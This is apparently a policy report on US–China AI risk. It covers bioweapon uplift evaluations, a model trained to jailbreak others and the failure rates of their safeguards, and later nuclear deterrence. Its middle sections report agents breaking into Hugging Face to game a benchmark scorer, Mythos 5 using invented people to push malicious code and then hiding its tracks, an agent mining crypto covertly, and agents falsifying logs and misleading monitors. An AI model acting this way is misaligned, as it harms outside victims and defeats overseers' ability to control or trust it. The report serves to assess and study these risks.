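The 4.16 figure measures correct answers and the 1.4 figure measures physical results. They also come from different people, tasks and conditions, so they are not competing estimates of the same thing.

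### What developers concluded in 2026

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic harm. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the first threshold but not the second. This was a precaution and doesn't prove that a novice could build a weapon with the model. Anthropic said it was difficult to be fully confident whether the model had crossed the first threshold. Similarly, OpenAI said in July that it was treating its GPT-5.6 models as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, a level at which it adds safeguards.

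Anthropic's evidence on the second threshold came mainly from experts who worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios. Biologists gave it a median of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert rated it as equal to a world-leading expert. It produced few original ideas, made numerical errors of up to a factor of ten, and dismissed practical obstacles until users challenged it.

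A separate exercise is more worrying, though its purpose was harmless. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the teams included plant disease specialists. The graders could not reliably tell which plans came from those teams, and the team that scored highest for innovation had no specialist. This suggests that a trained biologist can use a model to work outside their own field. However, the teams only produced written plans, and five teams are too few to measure the size of the effect.

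Anthropic had also judged the earlier Mythos 5 to be below the second threshold, but with less confidence. It called the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the assessment of Mythos 5.1, wants Anthropic to develop new tests for the second threshold, involve more people in its trials and commission independent assessments. These requests are reasonable because a company that wants to sell a model shouldn't be the only judge of its safety.

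### The July 2026 evaluation from Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026) is the most detailed Chinese evaluation, and it mainly tests safeguards. The laboratory trained a model called Intern-BioBreaker to write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make another model answer a request it should refuse. The laboratory then attacked 14 models, six Chinese and eight American.

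For each dangerous task, Intern-BioBreaker could try up to 18 times to get the target model to help, changing its approach after each refusal. Another AI model judged whether the answers contained usable dangerous information. If any answer did, the target failed the test for that task.

The safeguards in DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 failed on all 100 specialised tasks, such as making a pathogen more harmful. They failed on 60% of the tasks in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 26% in Claude Opus 4.8. On a second set of 200 broader requests, the safeguards in ten of the 14 models failed every time. Only six of the 14 models were Chinese, so at least four American models had no effective protection against this attack. Opus 4.8 was the most resistant, but its safeguards still failed on 59.5% of the requests.

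These failure rates depend on the number of attempts as well as on how readily a model gives in. If a model gave in on 5% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, it would fail about 60% of tasks after 18 tries. The laboratory also trained Intern-BioBreaker on data from the same collection as the 100 specialised tasks, which may have made it unusually good at them. Because an AI model judged the answers, nobody established that a person could have used them.

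The laboratory also ran two case studies. In one, GPT-5.5 produced altered versions of a flu virus gene that software predicted would attach more strongly to cells. In the other, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview designed DNA for viral proteins that a standard search tool did not recognise. The models also guided users posing as complete beginners to a plan.

According to the paper's main text, nobody made the hazardous proteins, for safety reasons, although the summary gives the impression that the laboratory physically confirmed the danger. A prediction about how a single protein attaches to cells doesn't establish that a whole virus would infect people. The search tool is also only one of the checks that a DNA supplier might use. The evaluation is therefore strong evidence that safeguards fail under sustained attack, but it shows little about what an attacker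 could build.

The same laboratory was more cautious in judging the danger in its 2025 evaluation, which introduced its red and yellow lines. It could not rule out that most of the models it tested had crossed the yellow line for biology and chemistry, and called for more detailed work before drawing firmer conclusions.

### From "the model knows" to "a novice could do it"

In Hong and colleagues' trial, about 95% of the participants given AI models failed to finish, even though the models already beat experts on exams and had their filters removed. This result is direct evidence against the inference behind many warnings about AI and bioweapons, that because a model knows more virology than most virologists, a novice using it could do what a virologist does. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, presumably because watching someone do a delicate task teaches more than reading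 about it.

A real novice would also face obstacles that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory, equipment and materials, divided the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. Participants didn't have to build a secret laboratory or hide from the police. Novices would also struggle to catch the mistakes that Anthropic's testers found, because they would need some idea of the correct figure to notice that one is ten times too large.

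There are also good reasons to think the risk is higher than the trial suggests. The trial tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of December 2026. Its participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. They had eight weeks, while an attacker could spend years. Tacit knowledge may also be a weaker barrier than experts assume, at least for some tasks, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or an AI model.

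A low success rate is less reassuring if many people try. In the pooled analysis, the upper end of the plausible range for completing the core tasks was about 15%, or 2.35 times the internet group's rate. If 100 novices tried, about 15 would succeed instead of the seven expected at the internet group's rate, though they would still be a long way from having a weapon.

Assessments of this risk might no longer depend on a novice's manual skill if the novice could send a model's instructions to a robotic laboratory. Such laboratories exist, but their owners can refuse customers, so an attacker would have to deceive them or buy the machines.

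On balance, the inference is unreliable for a complete beginner and much more plausible for someone with a biology degree who lacks one or two specialised skills. Such a person can work in a laboratory, ask precise questions and notice bad answers. Researchers have tested this group least. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends piloting trials of AI help for experts now and repeating laboratory trials about every six months. It also says that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect outside the laboratory.

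The known cases of suspicious use also involve trained people. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five groups of scientists whom Anthropic banned in 2026. One group wanted help with a grant proposal to make the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and cause worse disease. Such research can help develop vaccines, and Anthropic did not accuse anyone of planning harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld the scientists' names and countries partly because it was unsure of their aims. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the bans interrupted a weapons programme or ordinary research.

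### Barriers in the two countries

In the chikungunya case, the researchers used a service that automatically sent any request Claude refused to another AI model. The basic weakness of safeguards as a national defence is that an attacker in either country can look for the least protected model available in both. The Shanghai results suggest that the safeguards on several Chinese models would do little to stop such an attacker.

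American safeguards have gaps too. Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for 11 months in some of its work with contractors, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The danger was limited because the public wasn't using these systems, but the case shows that a safeguard can be missing for months without outsiders knowing.

Strict filters also block doctors and vaccine researchers. Constantin reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Anthropic loosened the model's safeguards in August 2026 so that they block about 85% fewer biology requests, but still bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

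Screening of DNA orders happens later in the process. Before shipping DNA made to order, a careful company checks whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. This can stop an attacker with perfect advice from an open-weight model. It fails if the attacker disguises the order or finds a supplier that doesn't check.

According to the Shanghai paper, the Biosecurity Modernization Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make screening of DNA orders compulsory. Leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have called for compulsory screening and record-keeping, and Shanghai AI Laboratory endorses their call. The United States and China have a practical reason to want the same rule, because DNA is easy to post and an attacker in one country could order from a careless supplier in the other.

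China appears to have stricter written rules for laboratories than the United States. Its 2021 Biosecurity Law requires researchers to classify biotechnology work by risk and bars individuals from possessing controlled biological equipment, with fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). Other regulations set four levels of laboratory safety and require ethics reviews. The United States restricts who may hold the most dangerous pathogens but generally lets private citizens buy ordinary laboratory equipment. In *Anthropic report*, a commentary on the five cases, Gounder (2026) criticises gaps in American rules on risky research and DNA screening.

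Written rules are only partial evidence of protection. The account of China's laws comes from a Chinese state-backed laboratory, which lists the rules but doesn't measure how well officials enforce them. Neither country's rules would do much to stop either country's military from running a secret programme.

Outbreak detection can reduce the severity of an attack, though it can't prevent one. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the two countries' systems failed in different ways. China had built a national reporting network after the SARS outbreak of 2003, yet police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease. In the United States, faulty test kits from the government's disease control agency delayed testing for weeks. A delay in either country would leave both with less time to respond, because the disease would keep spreading while officials were unaware of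 it or unwilling to report it.

### Chemical weapons

Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so the harm depends on how much the attacker makes and releases. They can still kill many people in one place. Aum Shinrikyo, whose biological attacks failed, killed more than a dozen people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

There is less evidence on AI help with chemical weapons. When Anthropic asked three chemistry experts to rate Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero, which is too much disagreement among too few people to support an estimate. The physical barriers are better established, because the United States and China belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which controls key ingredients and provides for inspections of chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable inspection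 system, and O'Hanlon notes in the Brookings collection that attempts to create one have failed so far.

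## Counting AI agents that attack without being told to

An AI agent can do some of the damage that terrorists, criminals and governments do, without anyone having decided to attack. In an unordered attack, an agent with a legitimate task takes a harmful step because the step looks like a way to finish the task.

Developers train agents largely by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can teach an agent to keep trying after the permitted methods have failed. Suppose a company asks an agent to get a supplier's price list by noon, and the supplier's website rejects the company's password. An employee would phone the supplier. The agent might instead break in, without anyone intending to harm the supplier, by logging in with another customer's password it found online and downloading the whole customer database to find the prices.

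### No one to deter

Deterrence works by convincing potential attackers that an attack would do them more harm than good. Nobody in the price list example considered an attack, so a threat could not have deterred anyone. Threats can make the companies that build and use agents more careful, but careful companies can still have accidents.

Intelligence about a rival's intentions doesn't help either, because spies look for plans and orders, and an attack nobody ordered has none. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems eight days before a security alert led OpenAI to investigate. A spy reading OpenAI executives' emails would have found no plan to attack anyone. It would have been more useful to know how many agents OpenAI was running, whether they could reach the internet, and whether anyone was monitoring them.

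### The break-in at Hugging Face

The victim was Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI was testing how well several models could write exploits on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

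OpenAI had meant these agents to work alone, but they found a way to leave each other messages. The company let researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

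The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed the scoring program would also check how they got the text. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version didn't check how the text was obtained, so the break-in could not have improved their scores. An outside analyst would have been very unlikely to guess any of this.

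Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. One hesitated until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated that message as permission. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and collected credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's messaging system. They also copied some private test data into a public dataset and broke into an application at another cloud company, Modal. On 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, the volume of agent activity disabled an internal software service at OpenAI. On 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

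According to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents only on 20 July, the day after its alert. One of its teams had noticed in late May that agents were using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related problem in early July did not know how serious this was. OpenAI says its software for monitoring agents' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests.

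The two investigations agree on the main events, and METR took no payment from OpenAI. However, Wijk and colleagues spent only six days on site and relied on AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", to read much of the material. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a separate summary that the extent of the damage was outside their remit. The account of the damage therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, which has an interest in playing it down.

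### Mythos 5 and a software maintainer

On 28 July, UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cyber test. It contained the problem within about an hour, but agents had been targeting outsiders since 25 July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

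In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. It submitted malicious code to a public open-source project, then invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI says that several attempts came close to succeeding, and that people's vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, stopped them.

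The agent had no instructions about whether to deceive people. In some runs, an error in the instructions led it to treat the task as having no permitted solution. It also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a fictional "persona" in the exercise, so AISI tested whether this mistake explained the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, restarted the model from just before it submitted the code, this time in a simulation without internet access. They added facts to its notes suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. Yet it continued the attack in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added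 an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Asking a model what it considers acceptable is therefore a poor way to predict what it will do in the middle of a long task.

Järviniemi and colleagues then put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
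|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |

The zero results for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 are not fully reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack looked difficult, so it might attack if doing so looked easy. Opus 5.5 and other recent Anthropic models often suspected that they were being tested, whereas Mythos 5 suspected this in only 2% of runs. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

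### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models behaved better. The newer models may have been trained better or may have recognised that they were being tested, and AISI does not think its results can show which.

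Four other incidents occurred in Anthropic's own cyber tests. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company with a similar name for its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

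Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It later decided it had trusted those statements too much, since the evidence that the systems were real was strong and Mythos 5 had tended to interpret it in whatever way allowed the task to continue. The model's explanation would also have misled one of Anthropic's new monitors, which read it and concluded that no real harm was occurring. But Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond its assigned task.

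These investigations produce very different rates. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and looked more closely at the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. It found only the seven runs behind its four incidents, less than one in a million. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one in five runs. AISI counted less serious actions, and it set a hard hacking task with the internet open, which few of Anthropic's transcripts would have involved. Rates can differ even between similar tests. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in Anthropic's replica of one incident, compared with 1% or less in AISI's scenarios.

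An assessor therefore can't use a single figure for a model's rate of unordered attacks. In a calculation like SaferAI's, the number of attempts becomes the number of times agents do a particular kind of task, multiplied by the chance that an agent does something it wasn't allowed to do during that task.

### Chinese cases

The best-documented Chinese case is smaller. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes ROME, an agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team was training. Without being told to, ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. The mining took computing power from the training, which raised the team's costs. According to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*, the researchers first took the security alerts for an ordinary problem, such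 as a misconfigured firewall or an outside hacker. They traced the alerts to ROME by matching their times with its training records.

AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that agents using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their abilities, which is misconduct but not an attack. In the opinion column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) cites incidents with Chinese agents as a reason for American and Chinese companies to share safety information directly.

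No public report describes a Chinese developer's agents doing damage comparable to the Hugging Face break-in. But no Chinese developer appears to have published an investigation as detailed as OpenAI's, and all eight models in AISI's scenarios were American. Because Chinese models' behaviour is largely unmeasured, the shorter list of Chinese incidents is weak evidence that Chinese agents are safer.

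Chinese officials follow the American cases. Global Times' *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks* (2026) relays a Ministry of State Security article about OpenAI agents that took over a German programmers' wiki in May and June and posted more than 10,000 messages on it. The ministry blamed a widening gap between the technology and its safeguards. It is evidently willing to accept that an agent caused an incident by itself, at least in a case where the victim was German and the facts were already public.

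### Warning, or product of the test?

Sceptics can point out that the American agents were taking hacking tests. They attacked the wrong targets, but their developers had told them to attack something, usually with safeguards off. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found AISI's result "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the disabled filters. OpenAI says its ordinary ChatGPT set-up can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such a test. Ciaran Martin, the former British cyber security chief, told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*) that people were lumping together different failures. The failures had a lack of monitoring in common, he said, and developers can fix that.

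These cases are also limited evidence about the danger to a state, because the agents had narrow aims. Blacking out a city would not help an agent get a better test score. None of the cases damaged critical infrastructure, and most of the systems involved belonged to technology companies.

But the damage doesn't have to serve the agent's purpose. OpenAI's agents crashed one of the company's internal services by using it too heavily, and Opus 4.7 deleted a real company's records because of a similar name. The same mistakes at a payment company or a hospital could do far more harm. ROME also weakens the argument that agents attack only when told to hack, because its misconduct began while it was being trained for other work. It is not known to have harmed any outsiders.

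The tests were unlike ordinary use but much like the work of a military hacking unit, which would want agents that have internet access and don't refuse hostile tasks. Such a unit might order an agent to map a rival's power company quietly and find that it had exceeded the order. Open-weight models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro also come without the safeguards that OpenAI describes, so whoever runs one has to provide the monitoring.

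The number of agents matters as well. If one agent run in a hundred million ended in a serious attack, ten billion runs a year by businesses would lead to about a hundred attacks. Nobody knows the real rate, and it can't be estimated from Anthropic's search because that search covered the company's own testing and training.

These cases are strong evidence that capable agents with hacking tasks and internet access sometimes attack outsiders, but weak evidence about agents that book travel or write reports. For now, the danger to either country comes mainly from AI laboratories, security companies and government hacking units. There are few enough of these for a government to ask each one how it contains and monitors its agents.

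### An American agent in a Chinese bank

Suppose an American laboratory tests an agent on a fictional bank that happens to share its name with a real bank in Chengdu. The agent gets into the real bank, copies customer records, deletes some of them, and sends so many requests that the payment system fails. Two million people can't pay for anything for six hours on a Friday evening.

The bank's engineers see a skilled intruder who is using rented American computers and has not asked for money, which looks like the work of an intelligence agency. Washington asks its own agencies, which truthfully deny involvement, but a guilty government would also deny it. The laboratory still thinks its agent is attacking a fictional bank. Chinese leaders would want an explanation on the night of the break-in, but if the laboratory took as long as OpenAI did, it would not discover the truth until nine days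 later. Chinese leaders might accuse the wrong party long before the laboratory came forward.

Each government would need different facts in the first day:

| Issue | The government where the agent is running | The government where the bank is |
|---|---|---|
| Is it over? | Which laboratory is responsible, and whether it has stopped every copy of the agent | Whether the intruder is still inside, and whether other banks have been hit |
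| Who did it? | Whether its own military or intelligence agencies had any part in it | Which addresses, accounts and times it can share so that foreign laboratories can search their records |
| Why? | What instructions the agent had, and who gave them | Whether anyone has demanded money, and whether the intruder was looking for secrets |
| What is the damage? | What the agent copied, and where the copies are | Which records are missing or altered, and whether the backups work |
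| Could it get worse? | Whether the agent shared passwords that other people could use | Whether customers are losing confidence in other banks |

If a Chinese laboratory's agent did the same to a bank in Ohio, American officials would probably suspect the Chinese state first, because they have spent years finding Volt Typhoon in their infrastructure. Recognising the model as Chinese would do little to show who was responsible if it were open-weight, because someone in any country could be running it. The laboratory might hesitate to admit fault to its own government, just as lawyers might advise an American company to wait.

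The bank in Ohio could also have trouble analysing the attack. After the July break-in, Hugging Face tried to use leading American models for its analysis, but they refused because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026) reports that the company instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which either bank could also use.

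Matching times, as the ROME team did, is probably the fastest way to identify the agent in either version. The bank's government would tell the other government when the intruder was active, and that government would ask its laboratories which agents were running then. Neither side would have to trust the other's account of its intentions, but they would need to agree on how to exchange the information. The laboratories would also need records that their agents could not alter. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the agent transcripts they evaluated. Most were small tests by agents that were learning how to hide their cheating.

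## Assessing attacks by states and the danger of blaming the wrong one

Chinese leaders would suspect a deliberate attack on the Chengdu bank because the United States is capable of one. But for decades the two governments have been able to do each other enormous damage, and neither has done so. An assessment of state attacks therefore depends more on what might make a government decide to attack than on what its AI models can do.

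In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson finds no widely accepted way to estimate the probability of a military crisis involving AI. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese scholar who replied to Sisson in the same Brookings publication, attributes this to a lack of data about how military AI fails in practice. Assessors can still identify conditions that would make an attack more or less attractive.

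### What a government weighs before it attacks

AI could make states less afraid of retaliation by hiding who carried out an attack or by enabling Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike". Such a strike would have to disable nearly all of a great power's forces at once, and nobody has shown that AI makes this possible. Disguising an attack is more realistic, but it mostly helps with attacks short of war. If a cyberattack accompanied a Chinese invasion fleet, an American president would have little doubt about who was behind it.

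Threats of retaliation also fail fairly often. Kempkey and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a great power had committed to defend an ally. In 41.4% of them, the commitment did not stop the adversary from escalating. Many of those cases predate nuclear weapons, which make the stakes much higher.

An attack also uses up the attacker's secret access. Once a port's cranes stop, engineers there and at other ports start looking for the intruder. Suppose a government thinks that sabotaging a port would be worth 10 points in peacetime and 100 at the start of a war, and sees a one-in-five chance that war will begin before anyone finds its hackers. Waiting is worth 20 points on average, so the government waits. If the port's owner installs an AI system that spots intruders well, that chance might fall to one in twenty. Waiting would then be worth only 5 points, and the government might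 prefer to attack now.

Fear of retaliation would usually outweigh such a small gain. In a crisis, though, hackers who were losing their access might press their leaders to use it. AI could also make governments less protective of their access, since they would lose little by revealing one way in if a model could find another within days.

Timing matters most in a crisis over Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The United States arms Taiwan and has left it unclear whether it would fight for the island. Disrupting American ports and communications would help China most while American forces were trying to cross the Pacific, and American agencies believe that Volt Typhoon's access is meant for such a crisis. American commanders would want access to the networks that direct Chinese ships and missiles for similar reasons.

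A year without a destructive cyberattack is weak evidence about the next one. In a hypothetical example, the chance of such an attack might be 0.1% in a normal year and 50% in a year with a war over Taiwan. If the chance of war is 2% a year, more than 90% of the overall risk comes from the war.

AI could affect when a war starts if leaders believed they had a temporary lead or were about to fall behind. A comparable open-weight model followed Mythos Preview after seven months, while an invasion takes years to prepare. A lead that short is unlikely to start a war by itself, but it might influence leaders who were already close to one. There was no sign of that in November 2026, when Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi told the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan,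 and Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence.

### How each government sees the other

In early August 2026, Bloomberg reported that officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and feared that someone could use it against China. They also questioned why Anthropic denied China access for ordinary purposes. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* notes that Bloomberg's sources requested anonymity because the matter was sensitive.

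According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the sources also told Bloomberg that China had no immediate plans to act against American developers but was preparing countermeasures in case Washington moved against Chinese ones. The countermeasures included sanctions and adding American AI companies to a list of restricted firms. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world* points out that such penalties would hardly hurt Anthropic, which does not operate in China. These outlets were retelling Bloomberg's story, so they do not independently confirm it.

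Some of this unease is public, including Chen Yixin's warning about Mythos the following month. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* describes a post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease" by Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television. The post accused Washington of retreating from its duty to guard the security boundaries around AI, and described American proposals for "control" as an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies.

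Beijing has some grounds for its reported fear. In May 2026, Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* reported that both countries were testing frontier models for offensive hacking and that the NSA was trying out Mythos. After meeting Xi that month, Trump told reporters that Xi had raised American cyberattacks on China and added, "what they do, we do too". CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* calls such comments unprecedented.

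An agency also has defensive reasons to learn what a model can do, so none of this is evidence of a planned attack. It is unclear whether the NSA still had access to Mythos by August. The Next Web reported that the administration had by then banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's tools, and that the company was contesting the ban in court.

American officials make most of their warnings about China openly. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a concept of warfare that uses AI to find weak points in American forces' networks for Chinese forces to strike. In its 2025 threat assessment, the US intelligence community judged that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models to create fake news, imitate people and support cyberattacks. These are judgements about plans, and the agencies keep most of the underlying evidence secret. But the broad ambition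 is public, and Qi (2026) writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* that Xi has repeatedly called for faster "intelligentization" of the armed forces.

Other American warnings combine concerns about security and commercial rivalry. In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused China of copying American models on an industrial scale. The copying lets those responsible "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to a passage quoted in Fox Business' *White House accuses China of 'industrial-scale' AI technology theft* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that an American lead was the best defence. But an attacker who uses a Chinese model need not work for China, even if Bessent is right about the models. The best public evidence that the Chinese state itself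 uses AI for hacking is still the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

Xiao Qian, another Chinese contributor to the Brookings publication, describes the relationship as a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. For example, if the NSA tests Mythos to prepare American defences, Beijing sees a weapon, and its response looks to Washington like preparation for an attack. Qi thinks this account is too generous to both governments, because each is also trying to use AI to change the balance of power in its favour. If Qi is right, reassuring each other about their intentions would remove only part of the danger.

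### Nuclear command, warning and hidden forces

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that it could still retaliate after a surprise attack. The United States has several thousand nuclear warheads and China several hundred, so China has more reason to worry about losing its ability to respond. Qi argues that AI could increase that worry by helping the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's forces. The weaker side might then feel it had to use its weapons before it lost them. This pressure would test China's official policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

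Truck-mounted missiles and submarines are the hardest forces to find. The best public evidence that AI can locate military targets comes from Ukraine, where a system called Avengers scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to a Ukrainian official whom Kempkey and colleagues cite. But those targets are near the front line, where drones watch constantly. A missile truck deep inside China could hide in a tunnel, and a submarine is under water.

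To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker would also have to find almost all of a country's missiles. If the country has 100 missile trucks and an AI system gives the attacker a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all 100 is about 0.6%, and on average five would survive. Even with a 99% chance for each truck, at least one would survive nearly two times in three. However, leaders who did not know how well the enemy's system worked might fear a disarming strike that was not possible.

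An attack on command or warning systems could blind a radar, show missiles that do not exist, or cut leaders off from their forces. AI models have taken over simulated company networks and a simulated industrial plant, but no published test has involved anything like a nuclear command network, which governments isolate and keep secret.

A more plausible danger is that commanders mistake a cyberattack with a conventional aim for the start of a nuclear attack, which could happen without anyone breaking into such a network. Sun points out that many missiles, bombers and satellite links serve both nuclear and conventional missions. Chinese commanders might make this mistake if American hackers disabled a Chinese satellite link to slow an invasion of Taiwan. American commanders could make it if Chinese hackers disabled a satellite that also carried American nuclear orders.

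Warning systems already produce false alarms without any attacker. Between 1977 and 1984, American systems produced 1,152 moderately serious ones, nearly three a week, and staff had to assess each one before dismissing it. If staff hypothetically had a one-in-10,000 chance of misjudging each alarm, the chance of at least one mistake over those years would be about 11%. If shorter deadlines or fabricated data raised that error rate to one in 1,000, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 68%. Such a mistake would not necessarily lead to a launch, because other people would still check the warning.

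Rushing can also weaken safeguards. Kempkey and colleagues describe how the US Air Force hurriedly put Minuteman missiles on alert at a base in Montana. For a time, a single crew could physically have launched them without authority. AI could help by checking alarms against more sources, but only if staff can tell when the AI is wrong.

| Nuclear danger | What is demonstrated | What is conjecture |
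|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attack on command or warning systems | Models can take over simulated networks that nobody is defending | That they could get into a nuclear command network |
| AI that locates hidden forces | AI can find vehicles in drone footage of a battlefield | That it could find nearly all of a country's missile trucks or submarines at once |
| Pressure to act first | False alarms and weakened safeguards, without AI | That AI would lead leaders to launch early |
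| Reliance on faulty AI advice | Models make errors and invent facts | That nuclear staff would trust them without checking |

### What the 2024 statement covers

In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then the US president, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, recalls in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that this sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials were sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. Sullivan has an interest in presenting the result as an achievement, but these obstacles suggest that China's agreement was more than a formality.

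The statement is a political commitment, without inspections or penalties, and it covers only the final decision. A president could comply with the statement and still personally decide to launch because an AI system had falsely reported an attack. Qi argues that the problem goes well beyond who makes the final decision, because militaries are building AI into many parts of the systems that inform it. Sun adds that people who are officially in control may do little more than approve what a machine recommends.

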